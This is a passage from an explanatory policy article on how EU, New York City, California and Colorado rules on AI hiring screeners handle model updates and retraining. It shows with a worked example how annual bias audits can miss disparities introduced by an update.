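Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 15 is in Section 2. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but both check compliance with Section 2, so they can do little for hiring systems before December 2027. Under Article 111(2), screeners already on the market by then become subject to the high-risk duties only after a significant change in their design. For adaptive systems, it may matter a great deal whether routine retraining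 counts as such a change.

### New York City's yearly audit and California's rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates who are selected or who score above the median, then divides it by the highest group's share. The law sets no minimum for these ratios. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but they don't need a new one when the tool is updated.

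A shortcut that appears the week after an audit could therefore operate for most of a year before the next one. An audit might also understate a shortcut's effect if it averages selection rates from before and after the shortcut appeared. In the earlier two-group example, both groups had a selection rate of 10% at launch, and an update changed the rates to 12.5% and 7.5%. If the law covers these groups and the update came three quarters of the way through the audited year, the average rates would be 10.6% and 9.4%, a ratio of 0.88. That is above the 0.80 threshold that American regulators often use as a rule of thumb, but the ratio since the update is 0.60.

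The audit also leaves out age, disability, dialect and first language. It measures only selection rates, so a screener that rewarded a useless template equally in every group would get a perfect result.

The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They do not require regular audits, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

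An employer that updates its hiring model every quarter but last tested it two years ago would have a weak defence, which is a reason to test each version. Complying with the rules would not reveal problems that arise between tests. The data could help an applicant reconstruct what happened, but only if somebody had also kept the old model.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before the main duties took effect. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

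The new law comes closer than New York's to accounting for changes in screeners. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires vendors to notify employers of any "material update" within a reasonable time. The definition includes new model parameters and default settings, if the vendor knows or should know they are likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. Vendors must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years.

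Retraining that made a screener give more weight to style should qualify. But a vendor that never tests for style might not realise that an update had this effect, and the notice doesn't have to include test results. An employer that changes the examples in its own prompt has no vendor to notify it.

Within 30 days, the employer must tell rejected applicants what part the system played in the decision and how to request more information, including the system's version number if it has one. A lawyer with many such letters could see whether rejections rose after a particular update. Applicants can correct false personal data but not the score, and they can request human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Employers may find the second requirement hard to meet, because people in the experiment by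 Wilson, Sim and colleagues followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

The law does not cover software that only summarises applications for a recruiter, without producing a score, ranking or other inference that influences the decision. An employer might argue that this exemption applied even if a language model wrote more favourable summaries of polished résumés.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction seems possible. A company could use those 60 days to send the missing notices or restore its changelogs without changing how much weight its hiring system gives to style.
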